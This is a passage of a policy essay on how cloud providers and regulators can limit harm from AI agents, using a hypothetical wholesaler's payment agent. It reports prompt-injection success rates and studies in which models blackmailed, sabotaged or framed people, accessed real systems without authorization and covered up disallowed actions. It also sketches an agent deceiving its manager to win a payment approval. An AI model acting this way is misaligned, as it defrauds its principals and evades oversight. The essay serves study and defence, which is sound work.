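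A model's resistance also depends heavily on how the agent works. In Anthropic's February figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Opus 5's browser result suggests that models have improved a great deal since then, but a company shouldn't assume that a score from one setting applies to another.

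The enforcement layer in *Bounded Agents* got its 3% against attacks that had all already beaten the model, so that figure isn't directly comparable to the 2.0% for Opus 5. A fixed rule also gives the same result on the 200th attempt as on the first. Training is more useful against an injected instruction to do something the rules allow, and nobody has to write a rule in advance.

### Malicious users

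Sometimes the harmful request comes from the person the agent is supposed to obey. If a clerk tells the accounts agent to pay a friend, the gateway can limit the agent to actions the clerk is authorized to take. Microsoft uses the caller's role to determine which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts work, and the agent cannot add to them. This also addresses a slower attack, in which a junior user conditions a shared agent to behave in a way that it later repeats while working for an administrator.

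Permissions offer much less protection when the user owns the account and the victims are outsiders. A customer who rents a machine and asks an agent to write malware needs only the permissions an ordinary programmer has. Either the model has to refuse the request or the provider's misuse monitoring has to catch it.

Refusals have improved unevenly. In Anthropic's cyber-related coding tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more harmless ones. In Anthropic's September tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful prompts somewhat more often. A determined user can also avoid refusals by running an open-weight model retrained to comply.

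### An agent pursuing its own aim

An agent can also choose a harmful step without being prompted by an attacker or a malicious user, because the step serves its task or some other goal. The rebuilt GitHub login was a mild case. Platform controls limit the damage whatever the agent's reasons are, but a capable agent may find a route that nobody thought to block. Alignment training is meant to make the agent less likely to look for one.

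*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of alignment training at Anthropic. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate to only 15%. When the examples also included the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%.

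A quite different set of examples, with one twenty-eighth as much text, did just as well. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Training on them also improved the model's results on a broader set of alignment tests. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the misbehavior rate was 19%.

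Training a model directly on the test dilemmas can hide misbehavior in other situations. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, its blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found in related experiments that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had trained on beforehand.

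Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less encouraging seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results. *Interpretability team priorities update* states that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Monitoring may become harder because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

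These accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed, mostly with older models, that some training carries over from conversations to a particular set of agent tests. Lindsey describes behavior across many more situations, including real ones. A near-zero score is therefore good evidence about situations that resemble the test, but an agent with access to a company's bank account will eventually face a situation that doesn't. For this harm, the wholesaler needs both training that makes an attempt unlikely and limits on what the agent can do if it makes one.

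### Authorized but unwise payments

The $4,200 payment for goods that never arrived passes every rule at the gateway. The model is slightly better placed to catch it because it has read the invoice, and it might flag a date that makes no sense or a product the wholesaler doesn't stock. But if the invoice is plausible, neither the gateway nor the model has any evidence that the goods are missing.

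Permissions specify what an agent may do, but not why it is doing it. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an authorization decision should draw on a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the information behind an action came from. A system with both could use an invoice as a source of facts, such as the amount due, without accepting it as authority to make a payment. This would help against hidden instructions, but it still wouldn't detect when a properly authorized payment is a bad idea.

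An agent can also stay within its permissions but still exceed its legal authority. Suppose the wholesaler's board requires two people to sign for any payment over $3,000, but nobody has updated the gateway, which still lets the agent pay up to $5,000. The $4,200 payment has a valid token and matches a permit rule, yet nobody at the company has the authority to approve it alone.

Blycha and colleagues argue that this gap is general. Technical controls can limit which resources an agent can reach, but they can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly granted its authority. An agent could also use a permitted email tool to agree on prices with a competitor's agent, which would be unlawful whatever its permissions. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each agent to a legal person and checking its actions against legal terms as it runs.

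Registration would make it easier to find out who is liable. The legal checks would work best for terms that are already precise, like the $3,000 threshold, which the wholesaler could simply add to its gateway. Deciding whether a payment is reasonable would still take judgment. Blycha and colleagues list testing their design in practice as an open question.

### Persuasion without a privileged call

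An agent can do some kinds of harm with words alone, without needing any permission. Suppose the gateway holds a $20,000 payment until the finance manager approves it. The agent falsely tells the manager that the supplier will stop all deliveries at noon unless it is paid. The manager approves, so the gateway now has a valid approval for the right amount and account.

The company that sells access to the model can filter the agent's message, but the message contains no insult, card number or planted command for a filter to catch, so most of the protection has to come from the model. Anthropic tests whether its models will run influence operations on their own. It also reports that Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in long conversations about elections. Neither test measures whether an agent would mislead its own manager about an invoice.

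Platforms can still help a little. A rate limit can slow an agent that posts thousands of messages, and an approval screen can show the original invoice next to the agent's summary. A company also has a legal reason to care about what its agents write. Blycha and colleagues note that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

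### When both layers miss

A company that uses both layers is unprotected only when both fail on the same attack. The chance of that is

P(model misses) × P(gateway misses, given that the model missed)

Suppose attackers send the wholesaler 10,000 poisoned invoices. The model follows the instructions in 2% of them, and the gateway would let through 3% of the payments requested in the invoices. These rates are close to those for Opus 5 and *Bounded Agents*, although the two tests were very different. If the failures are independent, 200 attacks get past the model and 6 of those also get past the gateway.

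Independence is a generous assumption. *Bounded Agents* forced the model to fail on every attack, so its 3% includes many attacks that a real model would have resisted. The attacks that get past a real model may be the ones that look most like ordinary work, and a gateway is more likely to allow those too. Suppose that 9,000 of the invoices ask for a payment to an unknown account, and the other 1,000 ask for a plausible payment to an approved supplier:

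| Type of attack | Invoices | Get past the model | Get past both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to an unknown account | 9,000 | 90 (1%) | 0 |
| Plausible payment to an approved supplier | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 33 (30% of 110) |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 33 |

The model still misses 2% of the 10,000 attacks, or 200. The gateway would still let through 3% of all 10,000 if it faced them, because it allows 30% of the plausible payments. But it lets through 16.5% of the 200 that got past the model, so 33 attacks now succeed instead of 6.

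The overlap between the attacks that the model misses and those that the safeguards miss can be much larger. When Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. If every attack that succeeded with the safeguards would also have succeeded without them, the safeguards missed about 73% of the attacks that the model missed.

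Vague instructions can weaken both layers at once. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully and 66.7% when the user left the choice of action open. An open-ended task such as "deal with the invoices" also tends to need broader permissions than "pay invoice 118", so the gateway is likely to allow more of the attacks that the model follows.

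People can also remove both protections at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. The models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards, and a configuration error in another company's test environment gave them access to the internet. Anthropic blames its operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

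The gateway adds no protection against fraudulent invoices for goods that never arrived, because it misses every one that gets past the model. Requiring a matching entry in the warehouse's delivery records would add protection, provided that the agent can't write the entries itself.

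## What providers gain and lose by enforcing

The wholesaler would gladly pay for a check against its warehouse's delivery records, because it loses the money when goods never arrive. A provider can profit from selling that kind of control, but it has less reason to build one that slows down a paying customer to protect someone else.

### Controls as a selling point

Many companies want agents but hesitate to run them. According to the research firm Gartner, cited by AI News (2026), 17% of organizations have deployed AI agents, while more than 60% expect to within two years. In a survey of 1,879 IT leaders by the software company OutSystems, 97% said their organizations were exploring agents, but only 12% used a central platform to control them. AI News also reports that only 11% to 14% of pilot projects have reached full production, and that weak governance and difficult integration are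 the most commonly cited causes.

These figures may exaggerate the demand for controls. A manager whose pilot failed may blame governance rather than admit that the agent wasn't useful, and Gartner itself lists unclear value as a leading reason for cancelling projects. Still, a cloud company earns nothing from an agent that a customer's security team refuses to approve.

Google has put controls at the center of its sales pitch. At its April conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai said customers used to ask whether they could build an agent and now ask how to manage thousands of them. Google combined its tools for building, running and governing agents into one platform, but most of the components were still in preview, according to Forrester's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026).

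Providers also want to avoid embarrassing incidents. Railway extended its 48-hour deletion delay to its API after PocketOS's founder publicly blamed the company for the lost database. In March 2026, after news reports linked outages at Amazon's online store to AI tools, Amazon published a rebuttal. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. But bad publicity motivates providers only when someone can trace the harm to them.

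### What enforcement costs a provider

Cloud companies charge mostly by use, so an agent stuck in a loop earns them money until the customer notices the bill. Few providers would want to leave a customer in that position, but they have little reason to stop the agent quickly. Strict defaults are a more serious commercial risk, because a developer whose first agent gets nothing but refusals may try another cloud.

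Customers loosen controls too. Silverlock observes that the people who set permissions may grant too many to avoid support tickets. Silverlock's design for Cloudflare therefore compares each task's permissions with the logs and proposes removing those that went unused across many successful runs. A person makes the final decision, because an unused permission might be needed in a rare emergency.

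Suspending an account costs the provider that customer's business. Let *M* be the profit the customer brings in, *L* the provider's own loss if the customer turns out to be misusing the service, and *q* the chance that this is happening. Leaving aside milder steps such as asking questions, suspension pays only if

*q* > *M* / *L*

Suppose a customer is worth $100,000 to the provider, and misuse would cost the provider $200,000 in legal fees, staff time and lost business. The provider gains by suspending the account only if it is more than 50% sure of misuse. If it also had to cover $1.8 million in losses to outsiders, that threshold would fall to 5%. Between 5% and 50%, suspension is therefore justified from society's point of view but not from the provider's.

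### Who answers for a bad rule

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under the shared-responsibility model. AWS usually says that it handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. For the accounts agent, AWS has to make sure the gateway applies the payment rule as written. The wholesaler has to write the correct rule, keep the list of suppliers current and route the agent's calls through the gateway.

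This division makes sense, because AWS doesn't know which suppliers the wholesaler trusts. But it also makes the customer responsible for some mistakes the provider helped cause. If the wholesaler copied AWS's example rule, which was supposed to cap trades but added up price lookups instead, the wholesaler would be responsible for the faulty rule. The division can also shift after an accident, as it did when Railway changed its API instead of leaving customers to guard their tokens better.

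Many of AWS's controls do nothing until a customer sets them up:

| AWS control | What happens if the customer does nothing | Separate charge |
|---|---|---|
| Roles and permission boundaries | A new role can do nothing, but a reused one keeps its old permissions | No |
| Policy in AgentCore | No rules apply until the customer attaches an engine, which then denies by default | Yes, by use |
| Bedrock Guardrails | No filtering | Yes, by amount of text |
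| Detailed logs of calls through AWS's MCP servers | No record of those calls | Yes, by number of events |
| Bedrock misuse monitoring | Runs automatically | No |

Misuse monitoring is the exception, and it protects AWS as well as the public. It covers what customers do with models but not which payments their agents make.

Price is probably a minor obstacle. In December 2024, AWS cut the price of its basic text filters to $0.15 per million characters. At that rate, filtering 1,000 invoices of 3,000 characters each costs 45 cents. The staff time needed to write, test and update the rules costs far more.

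Contracts leave most of the financial risk with the customer. AWS's standard customer agreement has long capped the company's liability at what the customer paid for the service in question over the previous 12 months. If the wholesaler pays $3,000 a year for the gateway and a fault in it lets the agent send $75,000 to a fraudster, the wholesaler could recover at most $3,000 under that cap. The agreement has also required customers to cover AWS's losses when an outsider brings a claim over their use of the service. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms, but an outsider harmed by the agent has no contract with AWS.

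### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A company may have commercial reasons to block an agent that does no harm. Amazon, AWS's parent company, runs a store that other companies want their agents to use, and it also has its own agents. PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand* describes Amazon's investment in the shopping chatbot Rufus and in Buy for Me, an experimental agent that completes purchases from other retailers.

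In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor that undermined its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In March 2026, a district judge barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order during the appeal.

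On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, so the case depended on who was accessing Amazon's. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Comet runs on the user's own machine and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. On September 10, the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

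According to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the judges limited the ruling to hacking law and the facts before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds. They also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A court might rule differently on an agent that connects to Amazon from its developer's own servers. Amazon lost the court order against Perplexity, but the ruling does not require Amazon to let agents in.

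On September 20, Amazon began blocking another agent, Meta's new personal agent Muse, after Meta declined to exclude Amazon from the service. Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity around the same time. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026).

Amazon's position has merit. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also argues that an app that buys from other businesses should respect those businesses' decision not to take part, and compares Muse to a food delivery app that takes orders for restaurants.

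The opposing argument is that customers should be able to choose who shops for them. In *Amazon Blocks Meta’s Muse AI Assistant*, Gruber (2026) points out that Amazon wouldn't stop a human assistant from placing an order for an employer. Gruber also suspects that Meta keeps other companies' agents out of Instagram and Facebook, so Meta may not defend this principle consistently.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, thinks website operators need the power to turn away hostile traffic but will claim more power than they need. He warns that if courts enforce every site's terms against its users, people could run into legal trouble because their agent visited a site whose terms they hadn't read.

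Amazon's security complaints would justify requiring agents to identify themselves and to use an OAuth token instead of a stored password, but they are a weak reason to exclude an agent that does both. Blocking agents because they compete with Amazon would encourage them to hide their identity, since an honest signature would only make them easier to block. This would undermine voluntary schemes such as Web Bot Auth.

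### Cloudflare and automated visitors

Cloudflare has a different conflict of interest. It blocks automated visitors for a large share of the world's websites and also sells tools for building agents. In July 2025, it made blocking AI crawlers the default for new customers' sites, though owners can change the setting. It also began testing a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for each page, with Cloudflare handling the payments.

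A month later, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers as an ordinary browser to get around blocks, and removed the company from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that an assistant fetching a page to answer one person's question isn't a crawler, and that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic.

Website owners have good reasons to want this service. A site funded by advertising earns nothing when an AI system reads its pages and answers people's questions elsewhere, and few small sites could block determined crawlers on their own. Because owners can override the default, Cloudflare has less power over any one site than Amazon has over its own store. But many owners never change a default, so Cloudflare's list of acceptable bots affects which agents can use much of the web. A mistake on that list could block a harmless agent from thousands of sites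 at once.

### Lock-in and competition law

Controls can also make it harder for customers to leave. If the wholesaler moved to another cloud, it would lose AWS's session histories and MCP labels and have to rewrite its rules. According to AI News, Google's governance tools similarly come with a deeper commitment to Google's other products.

Providers can also benefit from offering controls that work on other companies' clouds. Google's security business, Wiz, also protects agents built on AWS AgentCore and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to Forrester. Google can therefore earn money from a company that never moves its agents to Google Cloud.

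The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers with no more than two months' notice. As adopted, it also bans switching charges from January 12, 2027, including fees for moving data out. Companies that use several clouds at once may still have to pay for transfers between them, but only at cost. The Act would help the wholesaler move its invoices, but it wouldn't make its Cedar rules work on Azure.

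The EU may go further under its Digital Markets Act, which imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers," large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. On June 25, 2026, the Commission reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites lock-in and high switching costs, and finds that AI tools have become a decisive factor in companies' choice of cloud. Designation would bring duties on switching and data portability, according to the Dutch competition authority, ACM, and the companies would have six months to comply. Reuters' Foo reported then that a final decision would follow "in the coming months."

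The Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services* supports designation and accuses both companies of using their dominance to lock customers in. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) objects that the Commission would need specific evidence that AI will entrench the two companies, and that the Data Act already addresses switching between providers. Microsoft complains that the Commission is ignoring Google's growing power.

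The UK has chosen a lighter approach. In 2025, investigators for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services and recommended that the CMA consider both companies' cloud businesses for special regulation. The CMA's board decided not to make this a priority, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. Instead, in March 2026, the CMA accepted voluntary steps by both companies to lower data-transfer fees and make their services work better with others. It said that the companies needed to do more and that it would review their progress in six months. It also announced an investigation, which could last until early 2027, of Microsoft's business software, including its Copilot assistant.

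Tech Policy Press' *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* points out that the commitments aren't binding. In The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Kip Meek, who chaired the original investigation, nevertheless calls the decision sensible and pragmatic because voluntary steps reduce the risk that a remedy will backfire.

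Lower transfer fees will do little to help a company switch providers if its main obstacle is rebuilding its agent controls. A wholesaler, for example, might copy its invoices in an afternoon but could need months to rebuild and test its agents' payment rules.

### Harms that no customer pays to prevent

When customers want controls, providers can profit from selling them. This market demand works reasonably well when the customer bears the loss, as with a fraudulent payment, but it may not be enough in other cases.

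Customers have less reason to buy a control when most of the loss it prevents would fall on others. Suppose a wholesaler's accounts agent has a 1% chance each year of leaking every supplier's bank details. The leak would cost the wholesaler $20,000 and its suppliers $500,000, and a control that prevents it costs $2,000 a year. The wholesaler's expected saving is only $200 a year, so it doesn't buy the control, even though the combined expected saving is $5,200. The wholesaler would have a reason to buy it if the suppliers could sue for their losses, but the suppliers would first have to find out where the leak came from.

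Customers who intend harm create no demand for enforcement. A criminal who uses an agent to write scam messages wants fewer controls and may choose whichever provider checks its customers least.

Victims can sometimes buy their own protection. A bank can pay Cloudflare to block hostile agents, whoever runs them. But when AISI's agent used fake identities to pressure the volunteer, that person had to rely on personal judgment, as does anyone who receives a convincing scam email.

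Self-interest leads providers to stop some harm to outsiders. Mail services block network addresses that send spam, so a cloud host that tolerates one spammer can make email less reliable for its other customers. The incentive is much weaker when an attacker spreads an operation across several providers, because each may lose too little to justify looking for it. It is also too weak for very rare disasters. If an agent helped cause damage worth more than the provider, the provider couldn't pay for all of it, so it would spend too little on prevention even if it expected to be held fully liable.

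## Using providers as a tool of regulation

Governments could require cloud companies to prevent harm to outsiders even when doing so is unprofitable. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) argues that compute providers, the companies that supply the computers AI runs on, should act as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers. Airlines already play a similar role when they check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, as do banks when they keep records and block illicit transfers. Each large provider serves many AI companies, so a regulator could reach most of the industry through a few firms.

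### Four capacities, tested on agents

Heim and colleagues give compute providers four roles: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. They wrote mainly about frontier AI, the most capable models, which developers train on thousands of chips at once. Their proposal also covers running these models at large scale, but it leaves out services that sell access to ready-made models, such as the one that supplies the accounts agent's model.

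Providers' role in security applies well to agents. A provider that prevents the theft of a developer's model also prevents thieves from running it as an agent without misuse monitoring. Heim and colleagues think providers' usual defenses, combined with good security by customers, are probably enough against opportunistic attackers but not against well-funded, persistent ones. Better security of this kind doesn't stop an agent from misusing credentials its owner gave it.

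Providers already keep usage records for billing. The bill for a large training run is strong evidence of what the customer is doing, because few other activities occupy thousands of chips for months. The accounts agent's bill shows only that the wholesaler used a model for a few seconds. It can connect an account to a company, which helps an investigator who already knows which account to ask about.

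Verification carries over worst. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognize large training runs and estimate how many calculations they use, without reading customers' code or data. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report most training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the accounts agent's model performs 200 billion operations for each token, and paying an invoice takes 10,000 tokens. One payment then takes

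2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁴ = 2 × 10¹⁵ operations

The agent would have to pay 50 billion invoices to reach the threshold. At 1,000 a month, that would take about four million years. A fraudulent payment also uses no more computing than an honest one, so no threshold based on computing could separate them.

To learn more, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from the provider, might eventually let customers prove facts about their work without revealing the rest. The wholesaler might use it to prove that its agent ran with a particular set of rules in place, but not that the rules were good.

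Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as a highly feasible form of enforcement. They think a provider can't yet cut off a particular model on rented machines without observing the customer's code or data. A company that sells ready-made access to models can easily cut one off, and a tool gateway can refuse a single payment. Providers therefore have the most precise control over agents in services outside the paper's main scope, although Heim and colleagues accept that their approach could help there too.

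A law meant to reach agents would need to apply to sellers of model access and operators of tool gateways, as well as data centers. It would also need a trigger other than the amount of computing used, preferably the agent's ability to take actions such as moving money, deleting records or contacting strangers.

### Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to verify who its customers are and keep records of them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapted the idea from banking, after Microsoft suggested something similar. Egan and Heim proposed that the US government set a threshold of computing power above which providers would check customers' identities, look for fraud and report high-risk customers. The Commerce Department would run the scheme and revise the threshold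 as training became more efficient, and the government would seek matching rules abroad.

Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese companies from American clouds, because a provider can cut off remote access at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. They also worried that a ban would push customers toward foreign suppliers.

Their threshold would exempt the wholesaler, and they put off dealing with the computing used to run finished models. They did anticipate that an AI system might try to rent machines for itself, perhaps to make copies of itself. Checking that every customer is a real legal entity would make this harder, but an agent with a company's stolen login could still pass. The check also can't stop copying outside the cloud, and Blycha and colleagues warn that models may soon be able to replicate without access to a data center.

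For ordinary agents, an identity check is most useful after something goes wrong. The wholesaler would pass the check when opening its account, months before its agent read a poisoned invoice. If the agent then attacked another company, investigators could use the account's identity record to contact the wholesaler.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American infrastructure providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a report would include the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. The proposal rested partly on an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also rested on an order from Trump's first term, so it kept some of its legal basis, but it was still a draft when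 Lu wrote that fall.

Customer checks have since entered US law through export controls. According to the Federal Register (2026), a January rule made them a condition for certain chip export licenses. The buyer must screen remote users, and the applicant must list any who are located in, or have a parent company based in, China, Russia, Iran and several other places.

### The November chip rule and the White House accord

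The US went further on November 19, 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center when the supplier knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. If a data center starts serving such customers later, its operator or owner may need a license too. Data centers that already serve them have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face possible export restrictions. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers.

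The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100, an older AI chip, provides roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The rule adds together data centers that operate as one system, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading work across them.

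The rule requires suppliers, chip factories and data centers to investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, which makes it a demanding know-your-customer duty for one purpose. It applies to running models as well as training them, so a Chinese company running thousands of agents could exceed the threshold. But it restricts who gets computing power and how much, not what agents do. A criminal in an unrestricted country could run a fraudulent agent on one H100 without triggering the rule.

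The administration has taken a gentler approach to AI companies at home. On September 29, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

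*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies in the accord agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Google is the only one of the three largest cloud companies in the accord.

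These commitments concern how the companies govern their own frontier systems. They might have helped with the Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's own test agents did the damage. They don't require Google to check the payments a customer's agent makes.

Courts may move faster than legislators. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including that intrusion. Blycha and colleagues report that the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The case targets a developer, but a ruling on which safeguards and monitoring are adequate could also influence what courts expect of companies that host agents.

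### Hosts and resellers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. It has no separate category for a company that only rents out machines. A cloud company that resells another firm's high-risk system can count as a distributor, and must then check that the system has the required marking and documents. A company that puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it takes on the developer's duties.

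Companies that supply tools or services for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give its developer the information and technical access needed to comply. This could apply to the operator of a tool gateway. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, but not paying suppliers.

For systems that do qualify, the Act comes close to regulating agents' actions. Developers must build in automatic logging and human oversight and, as Blycha and colleagues note, assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Deployers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. But these duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028.

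Duties for developers of general-purpose models already apply. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies partly by the computing used to train them, must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These risks can include an agent built on the model attacking other computers. But when AWS resells Claude, these duties fall mainly on Anthropic.

None of these American or European measures requires a cloud company to check an ordinary agent's individual tool calls. The AI Act will affect some agents' actions by regulating the companies that build and use high-risk systems. The November rule affects agents only by limiting the machines available to them.

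### Five possible duties

Legislators who wanted to go further could choose from several duties:

| Duty on the provider | Main benefit | Main cost | How a regulator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify agents | Connects an agent to a responsible company | Less privacy and more paperwork for developers | Try to register test agents with false details |
| Keep logs | Preserves evidence | Storage, and a new target for thieves | Make test calls, then ask for the records |
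| Set limits by default | Protects customers who configure nothing | Blocks some legitimate work | Open an account and try to exceed the limits |
| Report incidents | Warns other possible victims | Staff time, and a reason not to look for problems | Compare reports with those from banks and victims |
| Suspend on order | Stops harm in progress | A mistaken order can halt a business | Issue a practice order for a test account and time the response |

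An identification duty could build on the legal registry that Blycha and colleagues propose. A bank might accept large payments only from agents registered to a known company, which would give honest developers a reason to register. But the duty would miss agents that use a person's browser session, and a criminal could register an agent through a shell company. NIST's work on agent identity could supply a common format, but it isn't finished.

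For most investigations, a provider's logs would only need to record which agent called which tool, on whose behalf, and whether the gateway allowed it. The provider could leave invoices and prompts in the customer's own storage. To make later tampering detectable, it could also send a digital fingerprint of each day's log to an outside party.

Default limits are the easiest duty to test because an inspector can sign up as a new customer and check them. A law might require a delay before an agent can permanently delete a database, as Railway now does, or before it can make its first payment to a new account. Customers with a good reason could change the setting, but so could those who intend harm, which makes default limits much better at preventing accidents than crimes.

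Incident reports are the hardest to verify because a regulator can't easily count incidents that nobody reported. Heim and colleagues compare spot checks of compute use to selective tax audits, and the same method could work for incident reports. The regulator could pick a few dozen serious alerts each year and ask what the provider did about each. During the Hugging Face intrusion, a shared reporting office might have matched the two companies' evidence sooner.

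Suspension on order is the most powerful of the five duties and the easiest to misuse. Heim and colleagues suggest milder steps, such as slowing a customer's access or turning off only the work that causes concern. For the accounts agent, an order could require disabling its payment token while still letting it read invoices. Suspending the whole AWS account would do far more damage to the wholesaler and might not stop the payments.

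Default limits look like the best place to start because providers can apply them without reading customers' data and inspectors can test them easily. But they mostly protect the provider's own customers. To protect outsiders, governments would also need incident reports and a narrow power to order suspensions.

### Access to customers' data

Lu argues that some forms of compute monitoring would violate the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies acting on their own. But if the government compels a provider to search customers' files, a court may treat the provider as the government's agent and hold the search to constitutional standards.

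Courts have mostly addressed when a provider acts as a government agent in cases about child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online services to report such material when they find it, but doesn't require them to look for it. In *United States v. Miller*, an appeals court therefore held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan customers' files. In another case, Facebook only had to state that it had its own business reasons for monitoring.

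By the same reasoning, a law could probably require AWS to report serious misuse it finds through its existing monitoring of Bedrock. A law that made AWS search every customer's tool calls for crimes would be much harder to defend, because AWS would be doing something new at the government's command.

Two federal appeals courts have ruled that investigators went beyond a company's own search when they opened automatically flagged material that no employee had viewed, while two others have disagreed. The disagreement matters for agents because a classifier can flag far more requests than a provider's staff could read.

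Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software to decrypt customers' data would violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of expression and the government can't compel speech. This argument seems less likely to succeed. If courts applied it broadly, it could threaten many ordinary rules that require safety features in software.

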